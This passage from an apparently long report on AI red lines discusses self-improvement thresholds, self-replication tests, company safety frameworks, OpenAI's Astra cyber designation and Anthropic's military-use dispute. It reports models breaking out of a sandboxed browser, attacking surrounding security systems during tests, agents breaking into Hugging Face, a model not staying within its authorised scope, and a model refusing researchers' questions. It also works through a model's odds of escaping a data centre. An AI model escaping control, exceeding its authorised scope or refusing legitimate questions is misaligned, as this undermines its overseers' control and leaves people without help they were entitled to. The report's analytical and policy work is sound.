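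The remaining difficulties were timing and competition. The company researcher who feared banning a harmless capability also thought that any limit fixed now would look silly in hindsight. The code figures partly support this view. In 2024, a rule against AI writing most of a company's code might have sounded prudent, and Anthropic has since passed that point without losing control of its research. That is little evidence about the next threshold, because people still choose the goals, the part of the work where Anthropic finds Claude weakest.

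Competition adds to the difficulty, because a line that binds one company or country may let another take the lead. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that people there tend to think an intelligence explosion is impossible or far off, and that Chinese companies care mostly about applications. This is one person's impression, but it would help explain why a line agreed among scientists in Beijing has not become a priority for companies.

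### Measuring the pace of progress instead

Developers have mostly drawn the line at how much AI speeds up research, rather than at what AI contributes to it. Anthropic's marker is a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

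This sounds odd next to a poll that Anthropic took in March. The median of 130 research staff estimated that they produced about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as they would with no AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, but both claims could be roughly right. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole project moves faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

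Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Suppose coding and running experiments takes 60 per cent of a project's time, and AI makes that part four times as fast. The project then takes 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55 of its former time, so it moves about 1.8 times as fast. The remaining work, such as choosing experiments and checking results, limits the overall speed-up.

A doubling is therefore a harder test than it looks, and it avoids some of the trouble with counting code, because retyping AI-written code would not change the pace of a company's research. But an AI system that improved itself slowly, with nobody involved, would stay under the threshold, and a company could cross it while people still controlled every decision. The comparison also depends on a guess about how fast the research would have gone without AI.

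The word "sustained" also causes delay, because a company needs time to confirm that a speedup has lasted. If AI doubles the pace of progress in January and the company waits until July to be sure, it will have made a year's progress at the old pace in six months, and the model that reached the threshold may already have helped to train its replacement.

OpenAI set a higher bar in the April 2025 version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The top level for self-improvement required either a superhuman research agent or a generation's worth of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A company moving at four times the 2024 pace would not meet the speed test. The research-agent test could catch a dangerous system earlier, but someone would have to decide what counts as superhuman. Claude already beats skilled people at speeding up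 a small training program when Anthropic sets the goal, but Anthropic still finds large gaps in Claude's own choice of goals.

Speed also doesn't measure oversight. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking how researchers spend their time and how often AI systems subvert human control, partly because capability tests cannot show whether oversight is keeping up. It also raises the question of whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. Anthropic has reported that in one week of July, about 6 per cent of its computing power for AI R&D went to safety work. The company cautions that safety research often needs less computing power, so the share may understate the effort.

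### Why some still want a line

Perhaps the best defence of red lines came from the former company researcher who thought them dumb but trustworthy. A crude rule gets some cases wrong, but everyone can see what it forbids, and a company under pressure can less easily persuade itself that its case is an exception. For someone who distrusts the companies' judgement, that may justify some false alarms.

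Supporters can also accept that one line will not catch everything. The World Economic Forum article presents behavioural red lines as a way to mark specific boundaries, not to cover all undesirable behaviour. In London, the experts discussed a narrow line for self-improvement, a ban on systems that update their own weights in real time. Weights are the numbers that store what a model has learned. An inspector with access could check whether they change while the model is in use, which is far easier than judging autonomy. But a model with fixed weights could still design and train a successor, so the ban would not cover the route to self-improvement that Anthropic and OpenAI are measuring.

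Another idea from that meeting was to tie restrictions to capability milestones, so that reaching one would automatically slow or stop development. The participants left the milestones undefined, and defining them would bring back the specification problem.

Even those who prefer flexibility cannot avoid defining a line. Anthropic says it would probably slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, and it accepts that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". A trigger that several companies in several countries can verify is close to a red line, even if it leads to a pause instead of a permanent ban. Transparency helps people see when AI is approaching the trigger, but they still need to agree on what the trigger is.

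The public appeals of 2026 have mostly put off setting a fixed line. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published a statement warning that automated research could outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It says society may need "the option to buy time", and that the world lacks the tools to pace progress deliberately. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, according to Kahn. These appeals keep attention on the risk without a fixed prohibition, and people who disagree about where the line belongs can support them.

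### Copying in a test and in the world

Self-copying should be easier to define than self-improvement, since a copy either runs or does not. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai released a paper titled *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They reported that two openly available models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, had made separate working copies of themselves, Meta's in half of its trials and Alibaba's in nine out of ten.

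The UK AI Security Institute was more cautious. In April 2025 it published RepliBench, which tests the separate abilities a model would need to spread by itself. Models succeeded on many of the tests and were improving quickly, but the institute concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. Later that year it reported success rates above 50% for the best models on its replication tests, but judged that an attempt to self-replicate would be unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Models released in 2026 may well do better.

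A test makes copying easier. The testers may give the model its files and somewhere to put them, whereas a model in a company's data centre would have to get past security, find computers powerful enough to run it, and keep the copy going after people started looking for it. Suppose it has a 90 per cent chance of getting its files out, a 50 per cent chance of finding computers, a 90 per cent chance of installing itself and a 20 per cent chance of escaping notice. Its chance of completing all four steps is about 8 per cent. If it made thirty independent attempts and nobody fixed the weaknesses in between, its chance of succeeding at least once would be about 92 per cent.

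Testers also often ask the model to copy itself. A model that does so has arguably had explicit human approval, whereas breaching the red line would require it to act without permission. These tests show that a model can copy itself, but not whether it would do so unasked.

Whether the Meta and Alibaba models crossed the line depends on its wording. In *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the organisers of the Beijing meeting described the aim as prohibiting the development of systems that can autonomously replicate. If the Fudan results are sound, and installing a copy without help is enough, the two models had already crossed that line in the laboratory. The line in the World Economic Forum article covers only unauthorised self-replication, so a copy made at a tester's request does not breach it. Neither company had promised to keep to the Beijing line, so neither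 had to choose between the two wordings. Both models stayed available to download, and both companies released newer open models the following year.

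## Developers' thresholds for intolerable risk

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the governments of the UK and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which sixteen companies promised to work out for themselves which risks they would not accept. The signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Two months earlier, the Beijing scientists had written down what no AI system should be able to do, but their red lines never had this kind of support from industry. Governments made a separate promise at Seoul to work on thresholds of their own.

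### What the companies promised

Each company agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how it chose them, give examples of situations in which its models would pose such a risk, and monitor how close its models were to the thresholds. It would publish the results in a safety framework before the next summit, in France. According to the text from the AI Seoul Summit, "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

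These thresholds differ from the Beijing lines because they mark risks that would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". If a model could coach a beginner through making a nerve agent, an absolute line would bar the developer from releasing it. Under the Seoul text, the developer could train the model to refuse such requests, filter its answers, measure the risk again, and release the model if the remaining risk seems to be below the threshold. The only part of the commitments that works like a prohibition is the promise not to develop or deploy a model at all, which applies only "in the extreme", when the company itself concludes that no mitigation is enough.

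The signatories also agreed that their approaches "may evolve" because the science was still developing, provided that they explained the changes in public.

### Who has published a framework

Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that tests AI models, counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025. Ten came from the original sixteen signatories, and the other two came from Magic and Nvidia.

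METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had still not published a framework ten months after the deadline: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. Zhipu's chief executive had signed the Beijing red lines, but the company had not set out its own red lines in a framework.

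METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks included conditions for halting deployment and eight included conditions for halting development. All twenty companies had agreed not to develop a model whose risks they could not control, but fewer than half had published the conditions under which they would stop developing one.

### How the thresholds are written

Weapons thresholds are the easiest to compare because nearly every framework has one. The entries below all concern CBRN uplift and come from the framework versions METR collected in December 2025.

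| Developer and level | Who receives the help | What the model would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | "Significantly help" them make or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them |
| OpenAI, High (biological and chemical) | Novices with basic relevant training | Give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 |
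| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Give uplift that adds expected harm "at severe scale", compared with having no generative AI |

The three companies worry about much the same thing, but a model could cross one of these thresholds without crossing the others. A small terrorist group with some money but no scientists fits Google DeepMind's description better than Anthropic's. None of the entries specifies how much help would be too much.

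A model's measured effect also depends on the baseline. In a hypothetical test, 5 per cent of beginners can finish a harmless practice task with the tools of 2021, 12 per cent with today's internet and free AI models, and 15 per cent with a new model. The new model adds ten percentage points over OpenAI's 2021 baseline, but only three over what is already available. A developer that always used the newest baseline could release a long series of models, each only slightly more dangerous than the last. OpenAI's fixed date and Google DeepMind's comparison with no generative AI both prevent this.

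Crossing a threshold usually leads to stronger safeguards, not a ban. Anthropic wrote that a capability threshold "tells us when we need to upgrade our protections".

### Why researchers find them too vague

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes company thresholds as "largely qualitative and/or capability-based". A phrase such as "meaningful uplift" identifies the right danger, but an enforcer cannot tell from it how much uplift counts. Risk also depends on more than capability. A model that can break into hospital software is far more dangerous if hospitals take a year to install security updates than if they take a day, even though it would get the same score on a hacking test.

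The wording of cyber thresholds varies widely among the companies compared in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). Magic's threshold, one of the most exact, was a model that makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to discover new flaws or break critical infrastructure. Amazon used "material uplift", and Microsoft used "meaningful uplift". xAI had no cyber threshold and relied on what it called a "basic refusal policy".

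*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The frameworks often used phrases like "may consider" for serious steps such as pausing development, and many did not make clear who would make the final decision.

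Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written, and a company may do more or less in practice. They also accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a company that adopted the best practice of every rival would score 54 per cent, so the field's youth cannot fully explain the low scores.

There is a case for vague thresholds. Microsoft argued that qualitative ones offer "important flexibility" while people are still learning how to assess these risks. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also found no clear methods for defining acceptable levels of risk or linking capabilities to them, so an exact number might only look rigorous. But somebody eventually has to decide what "meaningful" means, and under these frameworks the company decides, perhaps when it already has a finished model and a launch date. Legal penalties may even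 encourage loose wording, because a vague promise is harder to violate. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework.

### The Berkeley recommendations

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, suggest how companies and governments could make thresholds firmer. Because tests can miss what a model can do, the researchers recommend leaving a margin of safety by setting the threshold at a "substantial" increase in risk, before it becomes "severe". For self-replication, the threshold would be several levels before a model can copy itself.

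The researchers want a wider margin for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot take the weights back and users can train the safeguards out of the models. For these models, the limit might be halfway to the level of a human expert. The researchers would also ignore safeguards when setting some thresholds, since people can get around nearly all of them. This would remove the qualifier "unless adequately mitigated" from those thresholds and make them much more like red lines.

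Another recommendation is that developers require the whole plausible range of a test result, not just the best estimate, to fall below the threshold. In the trial imagined earlier for the Beijing weapons line, 10 per cent of novices finished a task with the internet alone and 15 per cent with AI, a rise of five percentage points. If the limit were a rise of ten points and each group had 40 people, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from roughly −9 to +19 points, so the developer could not rule out a breach. With 400 people in each group, the interval would run from about 0.4 to 9.6 points and the model would pass. The rule would therefore give a company that wanted to release its model a reason to run a bigger trial.

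Raman and colleagues also warn against judging a new model only by how much it adds to the risk from existing models. They call this a "slippery slope", especially for open models. They do not want companies to set the thresholds alone. They cite a survey of AI experts in which between 51 and 78 per cent agreed that third parties should set them, and almost 97 per cent thought it technically feasible to halt development or deployment immediately after a breach.

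Jackson and colleagues, from the same centre, propose calculating the risk with a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities that researchers can update as evidence arrives. Their example is phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. If AI triples the number of messages and doubles the share of recipients who are fooled, while better filters block half the messages, successful attacks triple. A test of the model's writing ability would detect only the doubling. The method's weakness is that many of the probabilities would be expert guesses, because there is little history to draw on for a rare catastrophe.

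The Berkeley researchers' own wording is also vague in places. They set the threshold for CBRN weapons at a model that is "substantially more useful" than sources such as the internet and technical manuals. For discrimination, they can use an established measure, the ratio between two groups' rates of good outcomes. A ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 is usually considered a small disparity. Regulators who want numbers will find them more easily for ordinary harms, which have already happened many times, than for catastrophic ones.

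### Which risks stayed on the list

Companies have added some risks to their frameworks and dropped others since 2024, but weapons have remained among the most commonly covered. In METR's December 2025 comparison, eleven of the twelve frameworks covered biological or chemical weapons, and nearly as many covered cyberattacks. None had a category for job losses or access to technology.

The frameworks covered loss of control less well. Only five listed a danger such as misalignment, self-replication or advanced autonomy, although three others covered automated AI research. Stelling and colleagues found that plans for reducing loss-of-control risks were "vastly underdeveloped" and often only described research still to be done.

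OpenAI shortened its list of thresholds in 2025. Its first framework, which OpenAI (2023) called a "living document", had included a threshold for persuasion, defined at its most extreme as a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief. OpenAI dropped the category because persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called this argument "entirely unpersuasive". He accepted that much of the answer to AI persuasion must come from society, but did not think that excused OpenAI. The revision also narrowed the weapons category to biological and chemical threats, which removed the thresholds for nuclear and radiological weapons.

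Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a persuasion risk, "harmful manipulation", to its framework. It also widened its weapons category from biological attacks to all CBRN weapons. Nvidia lists manipulation as well, alongside large-scale unlawful discrimination. Cohere's framework focuses least on catastrophic risks, with categories that include malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outcomes and insecure code.

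The leading developers mostly kept their frameworks narrow. The Seoul commitments probably helped, because they asked for frameworks "focused on severe risks", but the companies also wrote the frameworks themselves and did not have to satisfy anyone with other priorities. When a broader group is involved, the list of intolerable risks can grow. In a November 2024 draft of their recommendations, Raman and colleagues defined intolerable risks by the dangerous things a malicious user could do with a model. After workshops with people from industry, government and civil society, they extended the term to discrimination, toxic content and mass unemployment. They argue, reasonably, that a narrow focus on advanced capabilities distracts from harms that are already happening.

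### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

A threshold is easy to keep while every model is well below it. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with one that omitted its earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Stelling and colleagues had scored Anthropic's previous policy highest two months earlier.

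The new condition suggests that competition is the main reason. If a careful company stops and its rivals don't, one of them builds the dangerous model anyway, perhaps with fewer precautions. The careful company also loses customers, researchers and influence over how others behave. This fits Anthropic's later statement that it would probably slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

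An obvious objection is that the pledge now lapses when people are most likely to need it. If three companies' best models are within a few weeks of each other, none has a significant lead, so each can continue because of the other two, even if all three believe that the risk is too high. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that frameworks that measure risk against competitors "could enable collective weakening of standards over time", and Anthropic's later change is a good example of what they feared.

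The change is also hard to reconcile with the commitments Anthropic signed at Seoul, which made no exception for competition in the promise not to develop an uncontrollable model. Anthropic could point out that the commitments let signatories change their approaches as long as they explained the changes publicly. But the promise constrains a company very little if the company can drop it by publishing an explanation.

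Anthropic may still be right that a pause by one company would achieve little. If so, a company's own red line, however well worded, cannot do what its supporters hoped unless competitors have the same line and can check on each other.

### OpenAI reaches its Critical level

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels, High and Critical. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm worse, while a Critical one could open new routes. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development because they could cause harm before any customer has used them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires these safeguards to "sufficiently minimize the associated risks".

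If a model reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI had promised the stricter step of halting development until it had specified the safeguards such a model required. The online post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had not specified them when it adopted this version of the framework.

A model counts as Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in many well-defended critical systems. It also counts if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

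During a hacking test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At the time, OpenAI had not placed any model at this level. It responded by restricting models that could run code or reach the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, on the latest models it intended to release.

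On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the break-in. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before. It continued developing Astra, but paused internal activities that did not yet meet its new security requirements and monitored the rest.

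Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that many projects were still paused and the largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold. Some training and evaluation of Astra had continued because, according to the company, it met the new requirements. Under the precautions, monitoring a model took roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running it, and staff were supposed to stop the activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false.

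OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical and declared its safeguards good enough for release. In tests, Astra had broken out of a well-defended web browser and run commands on the host computer. It had also found and used two zero-days while working on a set of known flaws.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to customers on 3 September. It limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more people working on defence through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Ordinary users got a version with stricter safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards could slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

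### Whether the line held

OpenAI never fully halted Astra's development, so anyone who took its promise to do so literally has reason to feel let down. In its defence, the company could say that the halt was meant to last only until it had specified safeguards, and that it listed new controls on 7 August, the day after its preliminary finding. It could also say that Astra was not officially Critical until 1 September, by which time the safeguards were ready.

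Either defence makes the promise much weaker than it sounded. If the first is right, a company can end a halt by listing safeguards, even if it is still putting some of them in place. If the second is right, the halt does not begin until the company is sure, and the development it was meant to stop continues until then. The large training run for future versions of Astra restarted four days before OpenAI made the designation official.

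The line worked better as a condition for safeguards. OpenAI tested Astra with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, and Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks, along with a tempting chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did.

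These are real improvements, but it is hard to say whether they are enough. About one jailbreak attempt in twelve still got past Astra's own refusals, leaving OpenAI's filters and account monitoring to catch those that did. The company gave no estimate of the remaining risk, or of how much would have been too much. It also designed and ran the tests it reported. An internal group of safety leaders advises on whether safeguards are adequate, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

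The threshold still led OpenAI to announce a dangerous capability within a day of concluding that it might exist, to monitor every use of Astra with tools, and to restrict who could use its strongest features. It also gave outsiders a named level to ask about and a text to compare with the company's actions, which a general promise to be safe would not have done. But the two-week pause in training followed the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI later cited both the break-in and the early findings on Astra as reasons for slowing down, so it is hard to know how much the threshold would have achieved alone.

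The result is much clearer under the Beijing line on autonomous cyberattacks. According to OpenAI, Astra can discover new flaws in many well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI then sold access to the model with safeguards. The company had not promised to keep to the Beijing line, and Astra's tests were not attacks on real victims. But the Seoul approach allowed a model that the Beijing approach was meant to prevent.

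OpenAI also began to rewrite the framework as soon as a model reached its top level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was responding to models approaching or reaching thresholds that had been mostly hypothetical in 2023. Some of the planned changes would make the rules stricter, such as requiring evidence of good behaviour throughout training. Rules written before anyone had seen such a model were bound to need revision, but a company that changes its limits when it reaches them cannot expect outsiders to take the next set on trust. The timing looked worse because the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

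### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI showed more restraint with Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026 but shelved in September. Reuters said the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, OpenAI gave the model as an example of those it holds back "when we need more time to meet our safety standards".

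OpenAI seems to have decided to wait on GPT-6.1 Astra based on its own judgement rather than a published threshold. The thresholds in its framework covered biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but set no limit on how often a model may exceed its instructions. OpenAI did not say that the model had crossed a new line, and it had already released a model at the Critical cyber level. The framework may have had some influence, since a Critical model needs adequate safeguards and one that ignores its instructions is harder to make safe. But OpenAI still had to decide for itself which safeguards were adequate, as it had with the original Astra.

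OpenAI has since introduced safety cases, an idea the scientists proposed in Venice, and says a model must pass a safety review before each new stage of development. The scientists wanted outsiders to judge each case, but OpenAI says its internal advisory group may review its decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Neither body has to publish a limit in advance, so another company with the same test results could release its model without breaking a promise.

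## Anthropic's refusal of two military uses

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development but kept two other limits while the US government was threatening to cut it off from defence work. Its terms for the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, barred the Department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. These use prohibitions have more to do with civil rights and the conduct of war than with catastrophic risk, but few other companies have had to decide whether to keep a red line under so much pressure.

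### The two limits and the demand

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. In July 2025, the Department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military work were looser than its terms for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations, but they "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". That autumn, the Department asked for a clause letting it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not those two prohibitions. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract.

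Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each limit in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He called "mass domestic surveillance" incompatible with democratic values and argued that the law had not caught up with AI. Agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life". He defined "fully autonomous weapons" as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets". He objected mainly that today's AI is too unreliable for them. He thought they might one day be critical to national defence and had offered to help the Department make the technology more reliable.

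The weapons limit was therefore provisional. Only the surveillance limit comes close to a prohibition that applies regardless of the benefits, and even that is uncertain. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Department, said in a court declaration that Anthropic offered in December 2025 to consider exceptions to one of its red lines if officials called the company in real time.

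The Department said it wanted neither of the uses Anthropic prohibited. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in a statement quoted by WFMD that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. It objected instead to a supplier having a say. Hegseth told Amodei that the Department had many other vendors who "would never hold any veto power" over it.

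But the two sides meant different things by surveillance. For example, the Department could legally buy the location records of everyone in a city and ask Claude to work out each person's habits and friends. An "all lawful uses" clause would allow this, and the Department could still say, as Parnell did, that it does not conduct illegal mass surveillance. Amodei gave a very similar example of what he wanted to prevent.

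### The ultimatum and the two lawsuits

On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the clause or be designated a supply chain risk, a label that, according to Amodei, the government had never before applied to an American company. Hegseth also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that one threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. He refused on 26 February.

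The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Department six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have stopped a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude to answer customers' emails.

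The formal letter Anthropic received on 4 March was narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) read it as covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of the Department's contracts. He offered to keep supplying the models at nominal cost until the Department could replace them. The same day, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". They never reached a deal. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude from its systems. Government lawyers later argued in California that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts, but the judge attributed this to her temporary order blocking the measures.

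Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Department had relied on two statutes, and the courts reached opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The statute before her concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and she found no evidence that Anthropic was one. After 18 months of vetting, the Department had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance while both limits were in force. She also wrote that the Department was free to choose another supplier.

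On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this statute covers risks from "any person", so the Department did not have to show hostile intent. The majority also found that Anthropic's refusal of the contract term, not its public advocacy, led to the exclusion. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority accepted, among other evidence, that Claude had once refused to answer researchers' questions at a government agency.

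The judges' disagreement matters to any company considering a red line. If Lin is right about what caused the designation, Anthropic might have avoided it by keeping the same limits and saying less about them. If the D.C. Circuit is right, a supplier that insists on terms stricter than the law may be treated as a security risk even if it says nothing publicly.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree.

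For now, the Department can keep Claude out of its supply chain, but Lin's order still blocks the wider ban. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Department was moving its classified work to other suppliers. In November, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk and that the Department did not use Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But other parts of government still want Anthropic's technology. On 1 December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that Anthropic had made its cybersecurity model, Claude Mythos 5.2, available to vetted security teams in the US public sector.

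### Employees of rival companies take up the lines

Employees of Google and OpenAI began signing "We Will Not Be Divided", an open letter supporting Anthropic's limits, before Hegseth's deadline passed. The signatories urged the leaders of both companies to refuse to let the Department use their models for "domestic mass surveillance and autonomously killing people without human oversight". Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signatures on 27 February. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported over 450, almost 400 of them from Google, and by 10 March Fortune (2026) put the total at nearly 900. More than 100 Google AI employees also asked the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to draw the same red lines, according to The Decoder.

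The letter was meant to solve a coordination problem. Reece (2026) quotes the signatories as saying that the Department was trying to divide the companies with the fear that one of them would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand". A short prohibition helps because an engineer at Google can sign it without reading Anthropic's contract or agreeing with Anthropic about anything else. A promise to use AI responsibly in war would have been harder to organise people at rival companies around, since every company could say it was already doing so.

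Short wording also lets people support slightly different red lines. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the company's own deal with the Pentagon. According to Fortune, she objected to surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation. If a drone picks and attacks its own targets while an officer watches, ready to call it off, no human authorises the individual strikes. But a human does oversee them, so the drone might satisfy the letter, and Anthropic could argue either way about whether the officer is "in the loop". These differences did not matter while people were collecting signatures, but they would matter a great deal in a contract or a law.

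OpenAI had announced its deal with the Pentagon on the day of Anthropic's deadline, so its leaders did not hold out as the letter had asked. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI said in July that its defence contracts allow no use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, "to direct autonomous weapons systems", or for high-stakes automated decisions. If the contracts say this, the Department accepted from OpenAI much of what it had refused Anthropic. In a leaked message to staff, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", though he later apologised for the tone.

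The signatures are good evidence that a concrete line can attract support from outside the company that drew it, but they do not show that the line was the only reason people signed. The signatories were also protesting against the Department's threats, and most of them worked in a field where strong views on military AI are common. The legal briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit have the same limitation as evidence. They came from retired military officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, the American Civil Liberties Union and the libertarian Cato Institute, many of whom may have cared more about free speech or the limits of government power than about autonomous weapons.

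### Should a supplier set the limits?

The best argument against Anthropic is about democracy. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law, but neither chose Amodei. If each supplier of software, engines and satellites added its own moral conditions, commanders would have to check every supplier's conditions before an operation, and a company could block a lawful policy that voters had supported. Trump made a cruder version of this argument when he said that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief. Thayer (2026) put it more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a critical supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

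Anthropic accepted much of this. Amodei wrote that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered to help it move to another supplier. He claimed a right to refuse to sell Claude for two purposes, which is much weaker than a veto over what the military does. The distinction is less convincing if the military comes to depend on one supplier, or if every supplier refuses, as the employees' letter wanted. In that last case, the industry could in practice forbid something Congress had allowed.

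But elected governments may be slow to set the limits. Amodei complained that Congress wrote the law on surveillance before AI made it easy to combine scattered records. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI. A statute would answer the democratic objection better than a company's terms of service. Until Congress passes one, "all lawful uses" includes uses that Congress has not forbidden because it did not foresee them.

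### Why Anthropic kept these lines and not the pause pledge

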